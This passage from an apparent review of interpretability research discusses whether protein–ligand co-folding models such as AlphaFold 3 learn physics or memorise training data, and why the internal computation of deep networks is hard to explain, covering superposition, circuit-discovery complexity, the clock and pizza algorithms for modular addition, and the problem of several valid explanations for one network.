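This makes it hard to argue that transformers in general can't learn to represent forces, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and the same sun in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position and unknown masses were no longer a problem. Also, even if a force can be decoded from the activations, the model may not use it to compute the next position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes reveal only implicit knowledge, and only of quantities that someone thought to look for.

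An input-output test could check whether the network fits one ellipse to all 100 positions by giving the planet a sudden push partway through the recorded path. A network that fits one ellipse should predict the wrong positions just after the push. If the network's predictions followed the new orbit at once, that would be evidence against the single-ellipse explanation, but the network could still be doing several things other than calculating forces.

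### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. The molecule that attaches is called a ligand. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, from the protein's sequence of amino acids and the ligand's chemical formula. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands to within 2 ångströms without being told where the pocket was, while the best earlier method managed 38%. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

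A ligand stays in its pocket because opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form and the shapes fit. If a co-folding model computes these interactions, it should stop placing the ligand in the pocket once mutations have removed them. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this prediction on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. One version replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and another with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. A third replaced each amino acid with one very different in size and polarity. To check how the mutations should affect binding, they also ran simulations that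 calculate the forces between atoms.

| Pocket | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | Correct pocket; errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
| All glycine | 0.42 | Same way of binding in all four models |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Still drawn to the pocket; entirely inside it in two models |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | Still in the pocket, with little change |

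The glycine result is weak evidence against the model, despite looking damning, because ATP still binds to that pocket much of the time in the simulation. The other two results are much harder to reconcile with physics, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

The training data for all four models included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex absent from that data, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same place through all three alterations, while the fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, misplaced it even in the unaltered protein. When the researchers ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in place after the pocket was altered. Its confidence scores were little help in identifying these errors. Among predictions with a confidence above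 80, 78% placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered protein, and 42% to 52% still placed it there after the alterations.

So these models don't apply the physics of binding generally, and it is less clear what they do instead. In Jacobs (2025), *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, a University of Basel press release, Lill said that the models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". But they did respond to some changes to the bound molecule, which a model that simply looked up the protein and returned a stored answer would not do. As the researchers attached more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which blocks its hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, too early according to the simulation, in which it still had a 0.81 probability of being bound. When the researchers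 replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually pushed the molecule partly out, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly reacted.

The referees' reports, published in the article's *Peer Review File*, contain other explanations. One referee pointed out that developers built these models for pairs known to bind, so it's unsurprising that they can't recognise pairs that don't. Another raised the evolutionary data, an alignment of related proteins' sequences that co-folding models receive along with the protein's own. A few mutations barely change this alignment. Masters and colleagues agree that the alignment and any template structures would very likely stay the same, and use this to explain the failures. If so, the experiment altered only a small part of the input, and the results may be better evidence of how heavily the models weight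 the rest than of whether they have learned any physics.

The reply to the referees reports results for the same structures from two quick methods that do calculate with physical energies. One rated ATP's binding to the phenylalanine-filled pocket as stronger than to the normal one (−236 against −194 kJ/mol, where lower means stronger). The other, a docking program, put ATP back within 2.3 Å of its usual place in that pocket. The docking program started from the structures that the co-folding models had predicted, which may explain its error. Even so, a method can contain physical terms and still give the wrong answer here, so a wrong answer alone can't show that a model has none.

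Failures also occur with natural proteins. Some real ligands bind at a secondary, "allosteric" site instead of the main one. Pat Walters's *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes a comparison in which Boltz-1 misplaced most of these ligands by more than 10 Å, and co-folding models often put them in the main pocket.

### Similarity to the training data

If the models mainly reproduce complexes they have seen, they should be less accurate on new complexes that are less like those. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested this with a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). They rated each system by how similar its ligand,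 the ligand's position and the pocket were to those of a system in the training data. All four models were more accurate on systems with greater similarity.

Several checks support this result. A conventional docking program, given the protein's true shape and the pocket's location, did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder. Even for those complexes, the models usually found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand within it. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but didn't generalise noticeably better. The usual tests had hidden the problem because they contain mostly familiar complexes. In one popular benchmark, 87% of the complexes score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data.

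Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions. Their most striking evidence is that a crude baseline, which copies the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusts it slightly, came close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes. Copying could therefore explain much of the accuracy, but this result doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 copies. A model that had learned a rough general rule, reliable only near its training examples, would also lose accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. The models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand was a common type that appears in many different pockets in the training data, which suggests that they can generalise from enough varied examples.

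Results differed for a large set of unpublished structures. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used X-ray crystallography to find how 551 ligands bind to Mac1, a part of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 that drug developers hope to block. Of the 489 ligands with clear enough structures, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53% and a docking program 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled the nearest one in the training data.

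The two studies measure different kinds of similarity, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands. All of their ligands bind in the same pocket, and up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the training data cutoff. The models could therefore place new molecules in a well-known pocket without having seen similar molecules. Recall of individual ligands can't easily explain this, but the study doesn't test unfamiliar pockets.

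It also contains evidence that the models do not calculate binding from physics. Some ligands change the protein's shape when they bind. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which part of the backbone twists, and none of 20 in which a loop swings open by about 8 Å. Yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the surrounding protein wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models learn specific interaction patterns rather than deeper physics.

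Their results on three other proteins fit the referee's point about pairs known to bind. The task was to separate true binders from molecules that had looked promising but failed in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores gave AUCs of 0.46 to 0.61, close to guessing, while docking scores gave about 0.71 to 0.79. Docking had an advantage because it had been used to select the molecules, but a model that places ligands well can evidently still be poor at telling whether they bind.

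### Architecture, sampling or memory

Researchers have proposed quite different causes for these failures. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) attributes them at least partly to the architecture. It tests Boltz-1's design on a related task, predicting the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which is needed to calculate physical forces. The design did poorly. The energy depends on the distances between atoms, which Boltz-1 uses in a term that adjusts how strongly each pair of items attends to each other. The way Boltz-1 constructs this term doesn't suit the task, and simple changes to it improved the results considerably. This is good evidence that the design makes energies hard to learn, but it doesn't show what the trained Boltz-1 computes when it places a ligand. A model with a better design might also still learn to memorise if memorising works well on its training data.

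*Boltz-Perturb* (2026) attributes the problem to sampling instead. Co-folding models start from random atom positions and remove the noise step by step, so each run can end in a different structure. The paper concludes, from experiments that fed true coordinates into Boltz-2, that the model already encodes the correct ways of binding but that ordinary runs often fail to reach them. If so, a wrong prediction can't show that the model lacks the right answer.

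Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, also examined structures that Boltz-2 rarely produces. The method repeatedly alters part of the random noise behind a prediction to steer the model towards these structures, then corrects for the steering to estimate how often they would normally appear. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it was biased towards structures close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim interprets these results as evidence of both learned physics and memorisation.

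Even a full map of the structures that Boltz-2 can produce would not show how it computes them, because different internal steps could generate the same map. Telling those possibilities apart requires experiments inside the network. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* (2026) has begun such experiments on Boltz-1 by removing and swapping parts of its activations.

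## Why is the internal computation of a deep network hard to explain?

Running experiments inside a network is easy, because software can record any activation or replace it with another number. Using the results to explain the network's computation is much harder. Most of the obstacles are practical, so better methods or more computing power might overcome them. Researchers have also proved that some searches for explanations are intractable in general, but such a search may still be feasible for a particular network.

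### Training rewards the output, not the steps

Training lowers an error that doesn't depend on how the network reached its output. Two procedures for multiplying positive numbers, one using squares and the other using logarithms, can therefore have exactly the same error, even if people would find one much easier to follow.

Training can produce unfamiliar procedures even for simple tasks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum passed 12. The transformer instead used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

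This obstacle is practical, since developers can train for more than accuracy, for example by limiting how many units are active at once. But Sharkey and colleagues reported in early 2025 that many attempts to make activations readable had produced less competitive networks and had not fully prevented the tangled representations they were meant to avoid.

### Units that respond to several things

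A mechanistic explanation has to name the network's parts. Single units are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads can be polysemantic too.

Suppose a unit in a weather network is active for both thunderstorms and coastlines. If researchers label it a storm detector, they will wrongly predict that it is inactive over a calm coast. If they set it to zero to see what it does for storms, they also disrupt how the network processes coastlines.

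Researchers often label a unit, or a pattern of activations across many units, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method can miss other meanings of the unit or pattern. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same pattern very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, so it cannot be explained by giving it a single meaning. Other ways of dividing a network into parts may explain it better, but nobody yet knows how to find the right parts reliably.

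### Superposition

One proposed reason for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more learned features than it has units. A learned feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions among the activations, and in superposition these directions overlap.

Suppose a network stores three learned features in two activations. These activations can be negative, like the entries of a transformer's running vector. The features' directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), rounded to two decimals. Drawn as arrows, they have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The network stores several features at once by adding their arrows.

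To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are −0.5 instead of 0 because of unwanted contributions called interference. A unit that sets negative sums to zero can remove the interference in this case, but not in every case.

| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B and C | With negatives set to zero |
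|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, halves the readings when two are, and loses all three when they occur together. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present in half of the inputs, that share rises to 57%.

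Superposition also complicates experiments. The first activation changes when any of the three features appears, so it has no single meaning. If researchers set that activation to zero to remove feature A, they also change B. For an input with only B, the activations become 0 and 0.87, and the reading for B falls from 1 to 0.75. Older methods for finding directions don't help, because they can't find more directions than there are units.

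A layer with hundreds of units can hold many more directions than it has units, with little overlap between any two. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover these directions, which may be possible if the features are rare enough. So this also looks like a practical obstacle. But superposition is itself a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a feature and know little about how networks compute with overlapping features.

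### Interactions and redundancy

Even after researchers identify the right components, they have to find out what each one contributes. They usually test this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. When components interact, the effects of ablating each one separately may not sum to the effect of ablating them together. For example, if the output is the product of two components, setting either one to zero removes the whole output.

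*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network whose components each output 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. One component, P, copies the input x₂, while two others, Q and R, both copy the input x₁. Q and R always cancel, so together the three components output x₂.

If x₁ is 1, removing only Q or only R changes the output, but removing both does not. Someone who tests one component at a time will conclude that P, Q and R are all necessary, even though P alone is enough.

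Researchers could avoid this mistake by testing every combination of components. The 16 attention heads in Rai and Ganguly's jet classifier have 65,536 combinations, which a computer can work through. A network with 72 components has about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, which is too many to test.

Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, in which a component that produces the entire output seems to contribute nothing. Suppose a main component copies the input x, a backup component in a later layer computes x minus the main component's activation, and the output is the sum of the two. For x = 5, the main component supplies 5 and the backup supplies 0, so the output is 5. If researchers ablate the main component by setting its activation to 0, the backup computes 5 − 0 = 5 and the output is still 5, an effect called self-repair.

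Researchers can expose the backup component by holding it at its usual activation of 0 while they remove the main component. The output then falls to 0. Self-repair is still a practical obstacle, because researchers have to know which components to hold fixed, and a large network has many candidates.

### Proofs that finding circuits is hard

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how quickly the work of finding circuits grows with network size. They analysed multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers, a type that transformers also contain.

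| Task | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, up to a given size, that reproduces the output on its own | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Find a set of units, up to a given size, whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a small set of units that every such self-sufficient circuit must draw on | Intractable | Intractable |
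| Find a self-sufficient circuit of any size, and one unit whose removal breaks it | Tractable | Unknown |

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size) unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Under a second standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], these searches remain intractable even for networks with few layers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee finding even a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest.

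The task in the last row is much easier because the circuit doesn't have to be small. Researchers can list the units in some order, remove the first half, and check whether the remaining units still give the right output. If they do, the researchers remove more, and otherwise they put some back. Each check halves the remaining search range, so a million units require only about 20 checks. This search finds a working circuit and identifies one unit that is necessary to it, but many of the circuit's other units may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular discovery programs, which remove components one at a time, mostly find circuits of this kind.

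These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a fast method could still work well on the networks that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness by building special networks that encode a known hard problem, finding a group of points in a diagram that are all connected to one another. A trained jet classifier need not resemble these networks. Redundancy might make its circuits easier to find, because there would be more of them, but then no single circuit would be the only explanation.

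Researchers can also translate some of the intractable tasks, including the single-input version of the first task in the table, into a standard logic problem that existing software can often solve in practice. Adolfi and colleagues therefore write that their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks. But they also think the evidence so far counts against trained networks having a conveniently simple structure.

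The results concern one kind of search, and finding the smallest circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. A larger circuit may be easier to understand, and even with the smallest, someone still has to work out what its parts do.

Exact answers about what a network uses can be computationally intractable, just as answers to mechanistic questions can. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers the smallest number of yes-or-no inputs one must change to reverse a classifier's decision. For a linear model, one can find this number by starting with the inputs whose weights matter most, but for a multilayer perceptron the problem is NP-complete.

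### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may still fail on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a continuous range. They joined the full network and the proposed circuit into one larger network and used the verifier to prove that their outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other. Each circuit had to work for three images and all sufficiently small changes to them.

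The networks were small. For three of them, the components were filters, which are pattern detectors that a network applies across a whole image.

| Network's task | Components | Average circuit size, sampled inputs | Sampled circuits that passed the verifier | Average circuit size, with proof | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
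| Reading digits | 31 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The usual method took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed on some inputs close to the images researchers had used to find them. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. This is good evidence that agreement on a few samples is a weak test of a circuit, and that guarantees are possible.

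Hadad and colleagues also show how to avoid the mistake with P, Q and R. There, P works alone, P and Q together fail, and all three work, so adding a component can break a circuit. A stricter test requires the circuit to work whatever activations the components outside it take, within a certain range. Under some conditions, adding components to a circuit that passes this test can never break it, so removing components one at a time leads to a circuit from which no group can be removed.

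The guarantees cover only small regions around a few images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The digit network has about 10,000 trainable parameters, less than 1% as many as the small jet classifier.

### Concepts that nobody has named

Scientists face a further difficulty when they hope to learn something new from a network. They can look for the components that represent a known concept, or they can start with the components and try to work out what they represent. Only the second approach can reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

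The first approach is much easier. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the units that respond to a given concept is tractable. But the search needs one set of inputs with the concept and one without, so somebody must already have the concept to sort them.

Suppose a unit in a particle-physics network tracks the invariant mass of an electron–positron pair. Its activation would be the same for these three pairs, because each has a mass of 1,000 GeV:

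- 500 GeV and 500 GeV, moving in opposite directions
- 1,000 GeV and 250 GeV, moving in opposite directions
- 1,000 GeV and 500 GeV, moving at right angles

A physicist who suspects that the unit tracks mass can check this in minutes. Someone who had never heard of relativity would see three collisions with nothing obvious in common, and might settle for a familiar but wrong label, such as "high energy". Scientists could be in the same position with a protein model, since people can't predict a protein's structure from its sequence and may lack the concepts the model uses.

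Nobody has proved that people can't learn a network's unfamiliar concepts, but no known procedure guarantees that they will recognise them. An unfamiliar pattern might be a new concept, a quirk of the training data, or a mixture of several learned features that the researchers failed to separate, and comparing it with known concepts can't show which.

### Explaining the training

Explaining how a finished network computes its answers doesn't require explaining why training produced that network. The four-unit multiplier shows this, since its weights were chosen by hand and one can explain how it multiplies without referring to training.

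In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "learning opacity" to mean people's lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. They attribute it to three properties of training.

1. The result can depend strongly on how developers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to learn under one scheme and succeeded under another that differed in a single setting.
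2. Each change to a weight depends on all the other weights, and then influences how they change in turn.
3. The result is sensitive to the training data.

A deep network's computation is hard to explain even with complete records. Developers know the exact rule for updating the weights and can rerun it, but they often can't predict even roughly what changing the starting weights will do.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. That doesn't quite follow, because researchers might still learn to explain networks that have these properties. Meteorologists, for example, understand a good deal about the atmosphere even though small disturbances can change the weather.

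### Reasons for optimism

Sharkey and colleagues point out that artificial networks allow a level of access and control that is impossible in biological systems. Researchers can record every activation, change any one of them, and repeat the run with everything else the same. This makes proposed explanations unusually easy to test, but researchers still have to find the right parts and concepts to use in them.

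Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the main difficulty is complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. They expect a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, to predict important properties of training and of trained networks. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and simple laws that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data.

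The theory that Simon and colleagues expect would mostly describe averages and other broad statistics. It could predict how accurate a jet classifier will become without explaining what each attention head does. They compare the theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory could still help by showing what kinds of parts training tends to produce, which would give researchers a principled way to divide up a network.

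*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about very wide networks whose learned features barely change during training may explain why training succeeds, but not how a network acquires new features. Sharkey and colleagues found in 2025 that theories of why networks generalise had not yet produced mathematical tools that researchers could readily use to interpret those networks.

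## Can one network have several valid mechanistic explanations?

Two networks can compute the same function by different procedures, just as a product can be calculated using squares or logarithms. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks trained on modular addition with a prime modulus, such as 113, where 100 + 20 = 7. A related problem is that several conflicting explanations of a single network can pass the same tests.

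### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network eventually learned to add the other pairs too. It places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at k × a/113 of a full turn, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.

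1. The network looks up the cosines and sines for the two inputs, a and b.
2. It computes the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

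The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

Nanda and colleagues found weighted sums of the activations that closely matched the cosines and sines in step 2. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These removals show which frequencies the network relies on, but not how it combines the two angles.

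*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the clock and describes a second one, the pizza. The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles the midpoint's angle. A 12-hour clock face shows how this works for four pairs that add to 6, which sits at 180°.

| Pair | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Pizza: doubled angle |
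|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 30° + 150° = 180° | 90° | 0.50 | 180° |
| 2 and 4 | 60° + 120° = 180° | 90° | 0.87 | 180° |
| 8 and 10 | 240° + 300° = 540°, the same as 180° | 270° | 0.87 | 540°, the same as 180° |
| 0 and 6 | 0° + 180° = 180° | None | 0 | None |

The pizza procedure fails for the last pair because the midpoint of two opposite points is always the centre of the circle, so their sum can't be determined from it. If the number of hours is prime, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal. A network can compensate by using several circles.

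The clock procedure has to multiply quantities from one input by quantities from the other, which attention can do. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. (To double an angle t, it uses the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.)

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers on addition modulo 59, a normal one and one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, as the pizza procedure predicts. The normal network's scores did not depend on this distance. When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. Across many networks, increasing the strength of attention produced a sharp switch from pizza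 to clock. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, so most of them used some other procedure.

### One algorithm or two?

Since 2025, two papers with overlapping research teams have argued that the clock and pizza networks share one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, the units at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets to pick one. A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so the sets are only approximate.

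This account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. The account doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues' because McCracken and colleagues deliberately left out how each frequency's units perform their computation. They say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could perform that computation.

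*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that trained networks don't use the clock procedure at all. The researchers examined the inputs to the first layer of ordinary units after attention, including in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. A clock should produce a ring there, because it places each sum on the circle. Both the supposed clock and the pizza produced a filled disc, as the midpoints used in the pizza procedure would. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. The two designs' patterns were very similar, with a statistical distance of 0.03 between them, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and a design that keeps the two inputs' vectors separate.

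The trained "clocks" are probably not pure clocks, but they still differ from the pizzas. The pizza procedure responds equally to small changes in either input's vector, while the clock procedure generally doesn't. On this measure, the paper's appendix reports a "very strong difference" between the two designs (a distance of 0.78), although some individual networks overlap. A few units in the normal transformers also contain a term that depends directly on a + b, as a clock's would.

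Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all the designs compute the same map from pairs of points to a single point on the circle, but through different intermediate representations. By that standard, the squares and logarithm procedures for multiplying would also count as one solution. But the intermediate quantities matter for predicting how an altered network will behave. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the networks to a single circle, the pizza design's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, while the clock design's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

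The question is not settled. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still treats the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports the unified algorithm as a claim.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A network can run several procedures side by side. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. A complete explanation of such a network would list both. Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which explanations contradict each other and the available tests can't determine which is right.

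Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. At least two logical recipes give XOR:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

An explanation must identify the algorithm the network follows and the units that carry out each step. The researchers first found circuits that work on their own and looked for logic gates that the circuits' units could represent. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places in the network that could hold the intermediate results.

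| Test | What an explanation must do to pass perfectly | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | The circuit gives the right answer for every test input, with the rest of the network removed | 85 circuits |
| Consistent mapping | Each unit in the circuit acts as a stated logic gate, once certain ranges of its activation are read as 0 and others as 1 | 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit |
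| Causal alignment | Swapping an intermediate value between two inputs has the same effect in the recipe and in the network | 159 ways of locating the two recipes |

Causal alignment is the most demanding test of the three. In the first recipe, the inputs (1, 0) make x OR y equal 1, and the output is 1. The inputs (0, 0) make x OR y equal 0. If we substitute that 0 into the calculation for (1, 0), the recipe outputs 0. If a unit in the network holds x OR y, copying its activation from the (0, 0) run into the (1, 0) run should make the network output 0 too. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps for which the recipe and the network agree. Both recipes the researchers tried could score a perfect 1.

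One circuit can have many interpretations because its activations don't determine which values count as "on". Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, x and y, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes x OR y if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and x AND y if we count only 2.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfectly aligned mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one aligned mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

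These figures overstate how many different algorithms there are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts again when it is located in different units. The task also makes it unusually easy for an explanation to fit. Two binary inputs give only four cases, so an intermediate quantity has at most four values to match.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue in at least that many ways. This shows that the problem extends beyond logic gates, although the layers they searched had only three units each.

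### Do larger models have the same problem?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used a standard task in which the model reads a sentence that names two people and repeats one of the names, then has to supply the other. Two circuits did this perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

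Two circuits can have different connections and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence by copying, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct output was D. The researchers changed only how common the words (strictly, word fragments) were. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger.

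But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the copying. They concluded that the extraction program picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so structural differences alone are poor evidence of different mechanisms.

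A null result like this could mean that the tests are too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. The same tests did find different computations in this case. They could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points in the copying task, and they didn't cover differences inside a component.

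Mahale (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which studied GPT-2 small, an older language model, on the two-names task. Mahale ran one software library with 15,840 combinations of settings, each taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late layers.

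Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable, because they tend to get different examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would give for circuits of their accuracy. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is good evidence that the choice of settings can determine what an analyst reports, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the least accurate group was right 51% of the time, so many of the circuits barely performed the task they were meant to explain. The most accurate group was right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. With so few errors to compare, a low kappa is weak evidence that the circuits work differently.

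The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. One method may return interchangeable circuits even if other methods return circuits that work badly or do something else. To test this, researchers would need to take only the accurate circuits from different methods, compare their answers, and swap activations between them.

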